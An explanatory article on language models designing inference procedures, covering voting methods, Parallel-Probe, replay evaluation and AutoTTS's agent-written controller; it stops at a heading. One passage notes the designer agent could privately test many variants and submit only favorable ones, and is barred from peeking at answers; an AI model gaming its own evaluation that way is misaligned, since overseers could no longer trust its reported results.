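# Language models that design inference procedures for other language models

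## Hand-written ways of using more computation at answer time

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. How well it answers a question also depends on how many times it runs, how long each run may last, and which of the resulting answers is submitted. The program that controls these choices is called the inference procedure.

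Until about 2024 researchers wrote inference procedures by hand, but since then they have begun to give the job to language models. One model, the designer, writes and revises the program. Another, the target model, answers the questions, and its weights stay unchanged. Since early 2026 the designer has often been a coding agent, a language model that runs in a loop in which it can open files, edit code, run it and read the output. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the coding agent Claude Code as the designer in a system called AutoTTS. It compared the system's output with four procedures that people had written between 2022 and 2026: self-consistency, adaptive consistency, early-stopping self-consistency and Parallel-Probe.

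### Tokens, branches and harnesses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), the same question should give the same text each time. Sampling instead picks at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can produce different text and reach different answers. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling favor the most likely tokens more strongly. The experiments in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) use fairly typical settings, with a temperature of 0.6 and at most the 20 most likely tokens eligible at each step.

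Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. One such line of reasoning is called a branch. On competition mathematics, a single branch can run to 30,000 tokens or more. Computation grows with the number of tokens, so token counts are the usual measure of it.

The harness is all the code around the model, including its prompts, memory, tools, checks and control flow. The inference procedure is part of the harness, and sometimes all of it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in their overview of the field, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, that a benchmark score describes the full system of model and harness, not the weights. Two scores for the same model may describe quite different systems if the prompts, sampling settings or stopping rules differ.

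### Width and depth

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a model answers, to get better answers. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) defines it very broadly, including longer prompts and retrieved documents because these also add computation. Two dimensions are enough to describe the procedures relevant here. Width is the number of branches, and depth is how far the procedure develops each one.

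Adding width only requires running the model again. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes repeated parallel sampling as the most common form of test-time scaling. Changing depth requires intervening in the text, as in budget forcing, a method set out in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). To cut a branch short, the software inserts the token that marks the end of reasoning, and the model then gives its current best answer. To lengthen a branch, the software blocks that token and appends the word "Wait". The software can also force an answer as a probe, reading what the branch would answer if it stopped there and then letting it continue from where it was.

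Increasing width or depth does not reliably raise accuracy. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mapped the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, over many combinations of the two. Accuracy rose and fell along both dimensions, and combinations with the same total number of tokens gave quite different results. For agents, which act over many steps with tools, *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) found that width helped and extra reflection mostly did not. Picking the best of four runs raised GPT-4.1's score from 55.8 to 63.0 on GAIA, a test of web search and file handling. Having the agent reflect after every step gave a score of 55.2.

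The benefit of a larger budget also depends on how the procedure picks its final answer. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this on five low-cost reasoning models in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (October 2026). On programming tasks, one procedure drew two candidate programs and kept whichever passed more of the public example tests. Compared with a single attempt, it turned 31 failures into successes without turning any successes into failures. Another procedure drew three candidates and asked the same model to choose, and it scored 8.6 percentage points below a single attempt. Much of the loss occurred because the judging stage sometimes returned no usable choice, which counted as a failure. When Yang and colleagues replayed the same candidates with a rule that submits the first available program in such cases, the procedure scored 3.6 points above a single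 attempt at the same cost. That a simple fallback rule added 12 points suggests there is a lot of room for improvement in procedures that people write quickly and do not revisit.

In these tests, extra computation generally did not substitute for a better model. On mathematics, using three candidate answers and a judge raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's accuracy from 76.7% to 86.7%, at about 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95% with a single answer, for about 10 cents. The exception was programming, where Flash solved 99 of 100 tasks on a single attempt, with higher accuracy than Opus and at lower cost.

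### Voting, and cheaper ways to reach the same vote

Self-consistency is the oldest and simplest of the four procedures. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) observe that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. The procedure runs a fixed number of branches to the end, extracts their final answers and submits the most frequent one, even if it falls short of a majority. With 40 branches, Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that was hard at the time. Later papers use a version with 64 branches, called SC@64, as a baseline. The procedure makes no decisions along the way, so a trivial question gets as many branches as a very hard one.

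Voting also has a limit on its accuracy. As the number of branches grows, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, more branches only make the vote more likely to be wrong. ASC and ESC have the same limit because they try to predict the result of the full vote from fewer samples. At best, they normally match the accuracy of self-consistency with less computation.

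*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced adaptive consistency, or ASC. ASC draws one branch at a time and after each one estimates the probability that the leading answer is really more probable than the runner-up, rather than ahead by luck. It assumes that every possible split between the two is equally likely at the outset. After v₁ branches for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the leader's true share then follows a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. ASC stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half passes 0.95, or when it reaches a cap on the number of branches (40 in the original experiments), and submits the leader.

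If the first n branches all give the same answer, the probability is 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹. Three branches give 0.9375, just below the threshold, and four give 0.969, so ASC stops at four, where SC@64 would draw another 60. If one early branch gives a different answer, a count of four to one gives 0.891, five to one gives 0.9375 and six to one gives 0.965, so ASC stops at seven. If two answers stay tied, ASC keeps sampling until it reaches the cap. ASC therefore uses more computation on questions where the model's answers disagree. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Aggarwal and colleagues needed an average of 10 branches per question instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%.

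Agreement among four branches is evidence that the model tends to give that answer, not that the answer is correct. A model that consistently makes the same mistake will trigger the stopping rule just as fast.

Early-stopping self-consistency, or ESC (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *Escape Sky-high Cost*), replaces the probability calculation with a cruder test. It draws branches in successive windows and stops when all the answers in a window agree, submitting that answer. If no window is unanimous, it takes a vote over all the branches. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, a window holds eight branches and the maximum is 64. The easy question from the example above takes eight branches, twice as many as under ASC, and one differing answer in the first window adds at least eight more.

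Requiring all eight answers in a window to agree keeps premature stops rare. An answer that is not the model's most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so the chance that it fills a given window is at most 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Li and colleagues give 0.2%, using a normal approximation. On MATH, GPT-4 averaged 42.4 branches instead of 64 with identical accuracy. The much weaker Llama-2 7B still needed 62.5, because its answers rarely agreed. Early stopping of this kind saves computation mostly for models that are already fairly good at the task.

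Branch counts can be a misleading measure of the resources a method uses. ASC must finish each branch before deciding whether to start another, and in the original setting each new call also meant paying again for a long prompt of worked examples. ESC generates the eight branches of a window together and processes the prompt once for all of them. In Li and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K with GPT-4, ESC cost about half as much per question as ASC. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that the same number of candidates can differ widely in latency, GPU-hours and energy depending on whether the software generates them in one batch or over several calls, and that papers on test-time scaling often leave this out.

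### Parallel-Probe

The fourth procedure controls both dimensions at once. Zheng, Huang and colleagues noticed that when many branches run in parallel, the answer that eventually wins the vote tends to appear early. On average, it first took the lead at 31% of the length of the longest branch. The time after that is mostly spent waiting for slower branches to finish.

Parallel-Probe is a controller, an inference procedure that decides step by step whether to start, extend, inspect, drop or stop branches. It launches all its branches together and probes each one every 500 tokens, which yields a row of provisional answers at every checkpoint. Two rules act on these rows:

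- If the most common answer stays the same for a set number of consecutive probes, the whole run stops and the controller submits that answer.
- If a single branch disagrees with the most common answer for several probes in a row (the tested settings were 8, 10 and 12), the controller drops it.

Neither rule applies during a warm-up period, because early answers are unreliable. A warm-up of 12 probes covers roughly the first 6,000 tokens of each branch. Removing the warm-up lowered Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy on two contests from 25.8% to 23.5%. If the run reaches its maximum length without a stable answer, a vote among the surviving branches decides the answer.

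Hariri and colleagues point out that once a search has pruned every path leading to a correct answer, no later computation can recover it. ASC and ESC avoid this risk by letting every branch they start run to the end. In Parallel-Probe, the risk is greatest when the correct branches are in the minority, because it drops branches that disagree with the majority.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues ran all four procedures on the same stored branches. For Qwen3-8B, averaged over three contests, they found the following.

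| Procedure | Accuracy (%) | Total tokens per question | Tokens generated in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 68.6 | 1,101,000 | 32,000 |
| ASC | 68.6 | 399,000 | 399,000 |
| ESC | 68.6 | 772,000 | 134,000 |
| Parallel-Probe | 68.5 | 825,000 | 22,000 |

The last column approximates waiting time, because branches that run in parallel do not add to it. ASC uses by far the fewest tokens but would keep a user waiting longest. Parallel-Probe is the fastest, though it uses about twice as many tokens as ASC. It is also sometimes less accurate than SC@64, scoring 45.1% on Qwen3-1.7B compared with 47.0% for SC@64.

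### Contests, search sets and the frontier

The three contests in that average are AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad, and HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Both are hard contests for secondary-school students. They suit this kind of research because the problems have short, definite answers (in AIME, always a whole number from 0 to 999), so a program can count votes and mark the result.

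These contests are also small. Each supplies about 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Researchers repeat each test many times (64 for Parallel-Probe) to reduce the randomness of sampling, but this doesn't increase the number of problems. At an accuracy near 77%, the choice of 30 problems alone leaves a standard error of up to about 8 points. Comparing two procedures on the same problems is more precise, but a lead of one or two points on a single contest is still weak evidence.

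When a program or a person tries many candidate procedures and keeps the one with the best score, some of that score comes from luck or a fit to those particular questions. The standard precaution is to score candidates on one set of questions, the search set, and save another, the held-out set, for the final test. Zheng, Liu and colleagues searched on AIME 2024 and held out AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Hand-written procedures can have the same problem. For example, Parallel-Probe has several adjustable settings, and its developers examined them on two of the contests they used for their main results.

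Higher accuracy generally takes more computation, so a single number cannot rank procedures. Researchers instead plot accuracy against computation and look for the accuracy-cost frontier, the best accuracy reachable at each level of computation. A new procedure improves on existing ones if it matches their accuracy with less computation or exceeds it with the same amount. The frontier depends on how computation is measured. In the table above, ASC beats the other three procedures outright on total tokens, but it comes last on sequential tokens, where only Parallel-Probe and SC@64 lie on the frontier. Zheng, Liu and colleagues score AutoTTS on total tokens, so ASC, a procedure from 2023, is the most important baseline to compare it with.

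## Testing candidate procedures on stored reasoning

To score a controller, a search has to run it many times on each of many questions, which takes a lot of computation with live models. The controller that AutoTTS produced uses about 483,000 tokens per question on AIME 2024 at its higher setting. One pass over the 30 problems with all four target models (Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) would take 58 million tokens. Repeating the pass 64 times to average out the randomness would take 3.7 billion, and a search has to do this for every candidate.

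Zheng, Liu and colleagues avoid most of this computation by generating the reasoning before searching for a procedure. Each target model writes a large set of branches once, and the researchers store each branch with the answers it would have given at regular points. Candidate controllers then run against this store, the replay environment, without calling the target model again.

### States, actions and cost

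The formal set-up treats answering a question as a series of decisions. At each step the controller receives a state, which contains the question, the branches it has started, which of them are still active, how far each has run, the text so far, and the answers that probes have revealed. A branch's depth is measured in intervals of fixed length, 500 tokens in the experiments. The state excludes stored answers that no probe has revealed.

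The controller has five actions:

- **Branch** starts a new line of reasoning and runs it for one interval.
- **Continue** runs a chosen active branch for one more interval.
- **Probe** reveals the answer an active branch would give at its current depth, without advancing it.
- **Prune** removes a branch from the active set, while its depth and revealed answers stay on record.
- **Answer** ends the run. The controller's own aggregation rule, such as a vote, then turns the record into a final answer.

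Each hand-written procedure is one way of ordering these actions. Self-consistency, for example, uses only branch, continue and answer. A perfect search over this space would therefore do at least as well as the hand-written procedures on the questions used in the search, but a short search could easily do worse.

The cost of a run is

cost = (intervals generated, summed over all branches) + κ × (number of probes)

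where κ is the price of a probe relative to an interval. The set-up allows κ to be zero. A more realistic value comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pareto to Preference*, who built a later and larger store of the same kind and put a probe at about 30 tokens. With 500-token intervals, κ is then 0.06, and a controller that probes after every interval pays 6% on top of its reasoning. Self-consistency, ASC and ESC do not probe, so leaving this charge out slightly favors the controllers that do.

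The objective is to maximize the expected value of

correctness − γ × cost

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is the exchange rate between accuracy and computation. If γ is 0.0001, for example, another 100 intervals (50,000 tokens) are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point.

This formula describes the aim of the search better than it describes the rule for choosing the winner. After the last round, Zheng, Liu and colleagues keep the controller and setting with the highest accuracy on the search set, without using γ. They also instruct the designer to put accuracy first and to compare compute use when controllers have similar accuracy.

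The code also differs from the formal version. One function starts a branch and another advances it, and both return the branch's current answer and whether it has finished. A controller therefore cannot continue a branch without also probing it. A third function reads a new branch to the end and returns only its final answer, which is what ASC and ESC need. The controller prunes a branch by no longer advancing it. None of these functions returns the reasoning, so the controller can detect that a branch has changed its answer from 60 to 72 but cannot check whether the argument for 72 is sound.

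### How replay works

The method for building the store comes from the Parallel-Probe study by Zheng, Huang and colleagues, which used it in a testbed called SCOUT. Each target model writes 128 independent branches for each problem. Software probes each branch for an answer at the end of every interval, and the store keeps the answers and token counts.

Replay gives a faithful result here because the controller's actions do not change how a branch continues. Branches do not have access to one another's text, and a forced answer is not added to the branch's later reasoning. Revealing a stored branch one interval at a time therefore gives the controller the same information as generating that branch live. The main approximation is that the controller can draw from only 128 branches.

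Each evaluation draws a random subset of the 128 branches, and the reported figures are averages over 64 evaluations. The evaluations are not independent, because they all draw from the same pool. A procedure that uses 64 branches takes half the pool each time, so two evaluations share 32 branches on average. Averaging reduces the noise from random sampling, but if the pool happens to contain unusually many correct branches for some problem, all 64 evaluations are affected. Wang, Liu and colleagues give a similar warning about their own store, on which they run every controller with 1,000 random seeds. The seeds only change the order in which a controller receives the stored branches, so they don't show how a second search would have turned out.

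Because every candidate and baseline draws on a shared pool of branches, differences in score come mostly from the rules and much less from one procedure getting better samples.

### Two controllers on three branches

To illustrate the accounting, suppose the correct answer is 72 and the store holds three branches, with the following answers after each interval.

| Branch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
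|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 72 | 72 (ends) | | |
| B | 60 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 (ends) | |
| C | 45 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 (ends) |

A plain vote runs all three branches to the end. It uses 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 intervals and submits 72, by two votes to one.

The first controller starts all three branches, probes them after every interval and stops when the same answer has led twice in a row. After one interval the answers are 60, 60 and 45, so 60 leads. After two they are 60, 72 and 60, and 60 still leads. The controller stops and submits 60, which is wrong. It has generated six intervals and made six probes. Its total compute is therefore 6 + 6κ, or 6.36 when κ is 0.06.

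The second controller has the same stopping rule but starts probing at the third interval, and it prunes any branch that disagrees with the leader. At the third interval the answers are 72, 72 and 60, so it drops branch C. It then advances A and B once more, finds 72 in both and submits 72. A and B run for four intervals each and C for three, with five probes in all, so the total is 11 + 5κ, or 11.3. The plain vote gives the same answer, but the controller's total is about a quarter lower.

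On the formal objective, the first controller scores −6.36γ and the second scores 1 − 11.3γ. The second scores higher unless γ exceeds about 0.2, the value at which five intervals of computation count as much as a correct answer.

The store also includes the reasoning that comes after the point where a controller stops. The first controller stopped after two intervals, but the table shows that one more would have changed the vote. A live run would have ended the branches after the second interval, leaving no record of the later vote. Zheng, Liu and colleagues demonstrate a real case on their project page, using an AIME 2025 geometry problem whose answer is 104. Their first controller stops too early and submits 196, and later revisions correct this.

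### What replay cannot test

Replay cannot test a procedure that would change the text. A new prompt, a different temperature, a request to check the work, a hint passed between branches or a call to a calculator would each produce reasoning that the store does not contain. Replay also cannot test tree search, as The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* points out. Tree search splits a half-finished branch into several continuations, and the store has only one continuation for each branch.

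This excludes many of the ways people improve a model's answers. AutoTTS searches over how much the model reasons and which answers count, but the way the model reasons is fixed in advance.

Researchers can give a controller more options by generating and storing more material beforehand. For their system PersonTTS, Wang, Liu and colleagues stored branches from six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and continued each branch through up to five rounds of self-refinement. The controller can therefore also choose a model or request a revision. The store stays manageable because the revisions follow a fixed sequence. If a controller could choose among several kinds of feedback at each stage, the number of continuations to store would multiply with every stage. *Dream-RSI* (2026), which has the same first author as AutoTTS, instead stores the histories of whole discovery runs and replays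 them to test policies for exploring new ideas.

Waiting time is harder to replay than accuracy. The AutoTTS code counts sequential tokens as well as total tokens, but the study reports only the totals. Wang, Liu and colleagues store the time each branch took, then add up the times of successive stages, counting only the slowest branch where several run in parallel. This reconstructs the waiting time rather than measuring it on a working server. A live system that pauses some branches while it advances others must also keep the paused branches' intermediate state in memory or recompute it, and a token count doesn't include the memory use or the recomputation.

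All the AutoTTS experiments, including the held-out tests, use replay. For this set of actions, the accuracy and token figures should carry over to live use on similar questions. Savings in time and money are less certain. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that deploying their controllers would require validating them on the intended workload.

### The search loop

Claude Code does its work as designer in an ordinary folder of program files. At the start, the folder contains the replay code, working versions of ASC, ESC and Parallel-Probe, and the scores and execution traces of these three procedures. Each round then has the same steps:

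1. The agent reads the hand-written procedures and the controllers from earlier rounds, along with their scores and traces.
2. It works out what has failed so far and writes a new controller.
3. The evaluation code runs the controller on AIME 2024 with all four target models, at several budget settings.
4. The program, its scores and its traces go into the archive for the next round.

The search lasts five rounds, and whatever the designer learns from one round to the next has to come from the files.

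A trace has one entry per decision, recording the controller's input and its action. When the score shows that accuracy on a problem fell, the designer can use the trace to find a cause to fix, such as the controller stopping at the third probe because two answers matched.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues give the designer long and quite prescriptive instructions. The new controller must differ substantially from the three examples, not just in a few thresholds. It may use up to 64 branches, the same limit as the baselines, and must adapt both width and depth to what it observes. The researchers also warn the designer that early answers are often wrong and that each additional parameter increases the risk of overfitting. The search therefore starts with a good deal of human knowledge about test-time scaling.

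Progress across rounds was uneven. The first controller cut too many tokens and lost a lot of accuracy. Based on those results, the designer allowed more computation in the next round, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Later rounds alternated between cutting tokens and restoring accuracy.

The designer may also test more than five variants over the five rounds. The instructions encourage it to try alternative settings in a local sandbox, compare their accuracy-cost curves with the baselines and submit only the version it prefers. Each comparison is another chance to pick a variant that scored well by luck, and the archive records only the submissions. The instructions forbid the designer to look at the correct answers during these tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues later adopted a stricter arrangement, in which the agent can edit a candidate but only a separate program can run and score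 it.

### One parameter for every setting

In preliminary experiments by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, the designer tended to write controllers with up to ten settings, such as how long to wait before pruning and how much agreement to require before stopping. Five rounds are far too few to tune ten settings together, and the search tended to end at extreme values, with very early pruning and very low token use.

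To fix this, they allow only one adjustable number, β. The designer must write a function that calculates every other setting from β, and a larger β must mean a larger budget. In the final controller, β runs from 0 to 1. The limit on the number of branches is 4 + 60β, so it is 34 at β = 0.5 and 64 at β = 1. The confidence required for stopping is 0.85 + 0.12β, which is 0.91 and 0.97 at those same values.

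With this rule, testing a controller means trying several values of one number. This produces a curve of accuracy against computation, and a user can later choose a different point on the curve without another search. The rule also prevents some kinds of tuning, since nobody can lower the stopping threshold for a particular benchmark without also changing the number of branches.

The rule constrains the search less than "one parameter" suggests. The final controller has twelve internal settings, each a straight-line function of β with some rounding. The designer chose all 24 constants in these functions and could still fit them to the search set, particularly by using the sandbox. Because every setting depends on β, the settings can't be adjusted separately after the controller is written.

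### Testing the explanation of the ablations

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Zheng, Liu and colleagues ran the search once without β and once without execution traces. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four target models. Token counts are averaged over all three contests. The full version is the controller at β = 1.

| Version | AIME 2024 (search) | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Tokens per question | Search cost |
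|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoTTS | 65.2 | 57.6 | 36.5 | 575,500 | $39.90 |
| Without β | 60.7 | 54.4 | 31.9 | 93,300 | $46.40 |
| Without traces | 64.0 | 56.7 | 34.1 | 824,300 | $30.90 |

The researchers attribute the result without β to overfitting. They say the designer found aggressive thresholds that worked on the search set but failed elsewhere. The news site The Decoder repeats their explanation, writing that the shortcuts save computation in testing but hurt accuracy on new tasks.

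The results do not fit the overfitting explanation well. An overfitted controller should do relatively well on the search set and worse on new questions, but this one lost 4.5 points on the search set and 3.2 and 4.6 points on the two held-out contests. The published text describes a drop "from 53.1 to 49.0 on held-out benchmarks", but those averages include AIME 2024, which is the search set. The average loss on the two held-out contests alone is 3.9 points, slightly less than on the search set.

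The controller without β also used only a sixth of the tokens, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected. Results for the full AutoTTS controller suggest roughly how much. Across the same models and contests, it averages 53.1% at β = 1 and 51.4% at β = 0.5, where it uses about 308,000 tokens. This is a loss of about 1.9 points for each halving of tokens. Going from β = 0.5 to the controller without β takes another 1.7 halvings and loses a further 2.4 points, or about 1.4 points per halving. On this rough comparison, the controller without β is no less efficient than the full version, and the two may lie on much the same curve of accuracy against tokens.

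Which of the two is better depends on γ. The full version uses about 118,000 extra tokens per question for each additional point of accuracy. Someone who values a point at fewer tokens than that should prefer the controller without β, which would also score higher on the formal objective with γ set to match.

A proper test would lower β until the full controller also used about 93,000 tokens per question and then compare accuracies, but the ablation does not include this comparison. The instructions are also a possible confound, because the part that introduces β tells the designer that a controller at β = 1 should be reluctant to stop and free to use nearly the whole budget. If the ablation removed this part along with β, some of the difference in token use comes from no longer telling the designer to use more tokens.

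The search without β still went poorly. It keeps the most accurate candidate on the search set, so 60.7% was presumably the best it found in five rounds, below the 63.6% that plain voting (SC@64) reaches on the same problems and models. Because the search fell short on the measure it was selecting for, it looks more like it got stuck among controllers that use little compute than like it overfitted its questions. That agrees with what Zheng, Liu and colleagues saw in their preliminary experiments. It is a reasonable argument for β, but the claim that β prevents overfitting needs other evidence.

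The ablation of traces is easier to interpret. Without them, the search produced a controller that used 43% more tokens and was less accurate on all three contests, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. Because the controller was worse on both measures, a different trade-off between tokens and accuracy cannot explain the result. Zheng, Liu and colleagues note that Meta-Harness, a system that searches over whole harnesses, also benefited from detailed traces. The search without traces cost $9 less, perhaps because the designer had less to read.

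Each row of the table comes from a single search. A coding agent can write different programs from the same instructions, and there is no estimate of how much the results vary between searches. The large difference in tokens is probably real, but a difference of one or two points in accuracy could be chance.

### What the search cost

The full search cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes, or about $8 and half an hour per round. This cost doesn't include generating the stored branches, which the target models had to do first.

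The SC@64 results give a rough estimate of the tokens needed to generate the stored branches. On AIME 2024, 64 branches take 1,009,000 tokens per problem for the smallest model and 1,026,000, 887,000 and 911,000 for the others, which adds up to 3.83 million. The store has twice as many branches (128) for each of the 30 problems, so the total is about 230 million tokens. Probes would add around 6%. Including the two held-out contests brings the total to about 750 million, although the search itself does not need them.

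The cost in money is less certain because the price depends on who runs the models. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3-8b* page lists reasoning output at 5 yuan per million tokens in Beijing and 15.4 yuan in Singapore. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so if tokens are weighted by model size, as Wang, Liu and colleagues do in their accounts, the 230 million tokens are equivalent to about 99 million from Qwen3-8B. At around seven yuan to the dollar, those tokens would cost between $70 and $220. A team starting from nothing might therefore pay roughly $110 to $260 for the whole search, which is several times the published figure but still cheap.

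Zheng, Liu and colleagues probably did not have to generate the store again. The SC@64 scores and token counts in the AutoTTS study match those in the Parallel-Probe study to the last digit, which suggests that both used the same branches. Replay saves compute mainly because the store can be reused. By the estimate above, generating the AIME 2024 store took as much compute as four live passes of the final controller, and each further test takes almost none.

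Once the reasoning is stored, the designer model is the main expense. Ten more searches from the same starting point would cost about $400 and show how much of the result depends on chance.

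## The procedure the agent found, step by step

The winning controller, called the Confidence Momentum Controller, is several hundred lines of Python, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues print in full. According to a comment at the top, the agent designed it because three earlier proposals stopped as soon as the finished branches agreed strongly enough, and a chance run of agreement could make them stop too early. The new controller averages its confidence over time and waits for the average to rise before stopping.

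### One round

The controller starts by opening a few branches and running each for one interval of 500 tokens. It then repeats the following round:

1. Compute ASC's confidence in the leading answer among the finished branches. If no branch has finished, the confidence is zero.
2. Update a moving average: new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × confidence. The average starts at zero. Its change over the last few rounds is the trend.
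3. Once the warm-up is over, compare each unfinished branch's current answer with the leading finished answer. If they differ, add one to that branch's count of disagreements. If they match, reset the count to zero.
4. Drop branches whose count has reached the patience limit, but leave at least two running.
5. Advance every remaining branch by one interval, or by two or three if it agrees with the leader.
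6. Recompute the confidence and update the average again.
7. Stop and submit the leading answer if the warm-up is over, enough branches have finished, the average has reached the threshold and the trend is not clearly downward.
8. Otherwise, if the average is below the threshold and the trend is flat or falling, open new branches, up to the limit. This step begins halfway through the warm-up.

If every branch finishes or drops out before the stopping rule applies, the controller takes a vote among the finished branches.

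The table gives the settings for the two values of β that Zheng, Liu and colleagues report.

| Setting | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial branches | 5 | 8 |
| Branch limit | 34 | 64 |
| Branches opened at a time | 2 | 4 |
| Warm-up (rounds) | 6 | 10 |
| Patience before dropping a branch (rounds) | 8 | 12 |
| Intervals per round for agreeing branches | 2 | 3 |
| Smoothing factor α | 0.5 | 0.3 |
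| Window for the trend (rounds) | 5 | 8 |
| Finished branches needed to stop | 4 | 5 |
| Average confidence needed to stop | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Largest fall in the average that still allows stopping | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Largest rise in the average that still allows new branches | 0.025 | 0.01 |

### A stopping decision in numbers

Suppose β is 0.5, the warm-up is over and no branch has finished yet, so the average is zero. In the next round, four branches finish with the same answer, giving a confidence of 0.969. ASC would stop at once, but the controller must continue until its average reaches the threshold of 0.91. If the confidence stays at 0.969, the average after successive updates is 0.484, 0.727, 0.848, 0.908 and 0.938, so the controller needs five updates.

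The average is updated once at the end of the round in which the branches finish, then twice in each later round. The controller therefore reaches five updates and stops two rounds after the answers arrive. With one update per round, it would stop four rounds after they arrive.

At β = 1 the controller waits longer. Four matching answers never suffice, because their confidence of 0.969 is below the threshold of 0.97. Five give a confidence of 0.984, but with α at 0.3 the average needs 12 updates to pass 0.97, so the controller stops six rounds later. In practice other branches would finish during the wait. If they agreed, the average would rise faster, and if they disagreed, the controller might not stop at all. Smoothing helps here by giving slower branches a short time to change the result.

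The condition on the trend, which gives the controller the word "momentum" in its name, almost never affects when the controller stops. It can block a stop only if the average is above the threshold now but was clearly higher a few rounds ago. If the average had been that high while the stopping rule was active, the run would already have ended, so the peak must have come before the rule became active. The average can hardly get that high with too few finished branches, so the peak would normally have to come during the warm-up, when the oldest branches have run for at most 5,500 tokens. This should be very rare, because branches in the SC@64 results average between about 14,000 and 20,000 tokens, depending on the model and contest.

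### Opening branches before there is any evidence

The trend matters more for opening branches. Once some branches have finished, strong gains in confidence hold back new branches and stagnation triggers them, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues describe. Their description doesn't hold before then, because the confidence and the average are both zero, and the code treats the resulting flat trend as stagnation. From halfway through the warm-up, the controller therefore opens new branches every round while none has finished.

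At β = 0.5, the controller adds two branches per round from the fourth round and reaches its limit of 34 in the eighteenth. At β = 1, it adds four per round from the sixth and reaches 64 in the nineteenth. By that point the oldest branches have run for about 10,000 tokens. If no branch finishes sooner, the controller opens every branch it is allowed, regardless of how the answers look.

The token counts fit this reading. The branch limit at β = 1 is 1.88 times the limit at β = 0.5, and across the twelve combinations of model and contest, token use at β = 1 is between 1.80 and 1.91 times token use at β = 0.5. The two ratios would have no particular reason to match so closely if the controller usually opened far fewer branches than its limit allows. Other settings also change with β, so this isn't proof, but β seems to work largely as a cap on the number of branches.

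### Which branches get to vote

Once the first branch finishes, its answer becomes the leading answer. After the warm-up, the controller compares every unfinished branch with the leading answer, even if only one branch supports it. Parallel-Probe instead compares each branch with the most common current answer across all branches.

The warm-up also counts rounds of the whole run, so a branch that opens later gets no warm-up of its own. If a new branch keeps disagreeing with an existing leading answer, the controller drops the branch after 4,000 tokens at β = 0.5 or 6,000 at β = 1. Most branches are far from finished by then. The cutoff at β = 0.5 is earlier than Parallel-Probe, with its 12-probe warm-up, drops any branch. This is odd because the designer's instructions warn that early answers are often wrong. The rule, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues call "conservative branch abandonment",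 is fairly conservative for the initial branches but much less so for later ones.

Branches that agree with the leader move up to three times as fast. Suppose β is 1, one branch has finished with the answer 72, and four others each need six more intervals. Two of them currently answer 72 and two answer 60. The first pair finishes after two rounds, which makes the count three to zero and the confidence 0.94. The second pair finishes four rounds later, and the confidence falls to 0.66. The controller ends up with the same five answers, but for four rounds the agreement looks much stronger than it is.

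This weakens the statistical meaning of the confidence. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper that derives the formula, treats it as the probability that the leader stays ahead if sampling continues. That interpretation works if the finished answers are a fair sample of the model's answers. Here the controller speeds up the answers that agree and discards many of those that don't, so a confidence of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance that the leader is the model's most probable answer. The confidence can still be useful for deciding when to stop, but the threshold needs testing against results.

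Favoring branches that finish early may still be a good idea. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers to each question from four large reasoning models. With the 670-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the shortest branch was correct on 83.3% of the mathematics problems, a random one on 78.2% and the longest on 58.9%. Their procedure, short-m@k, runs k branches in parallel, stops when the first m finish and takes a vote among those. With m set to three, it beat ordinary voting at every compute budget and took up to 33% less time. The Confidence Momentum Controller also votes only on finished branches and tends to stop before the slow ones are done, so some of its success may come from favoring short branches.

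### Where the comments and the code disagree

Several comments in the listing do not match what the program does:

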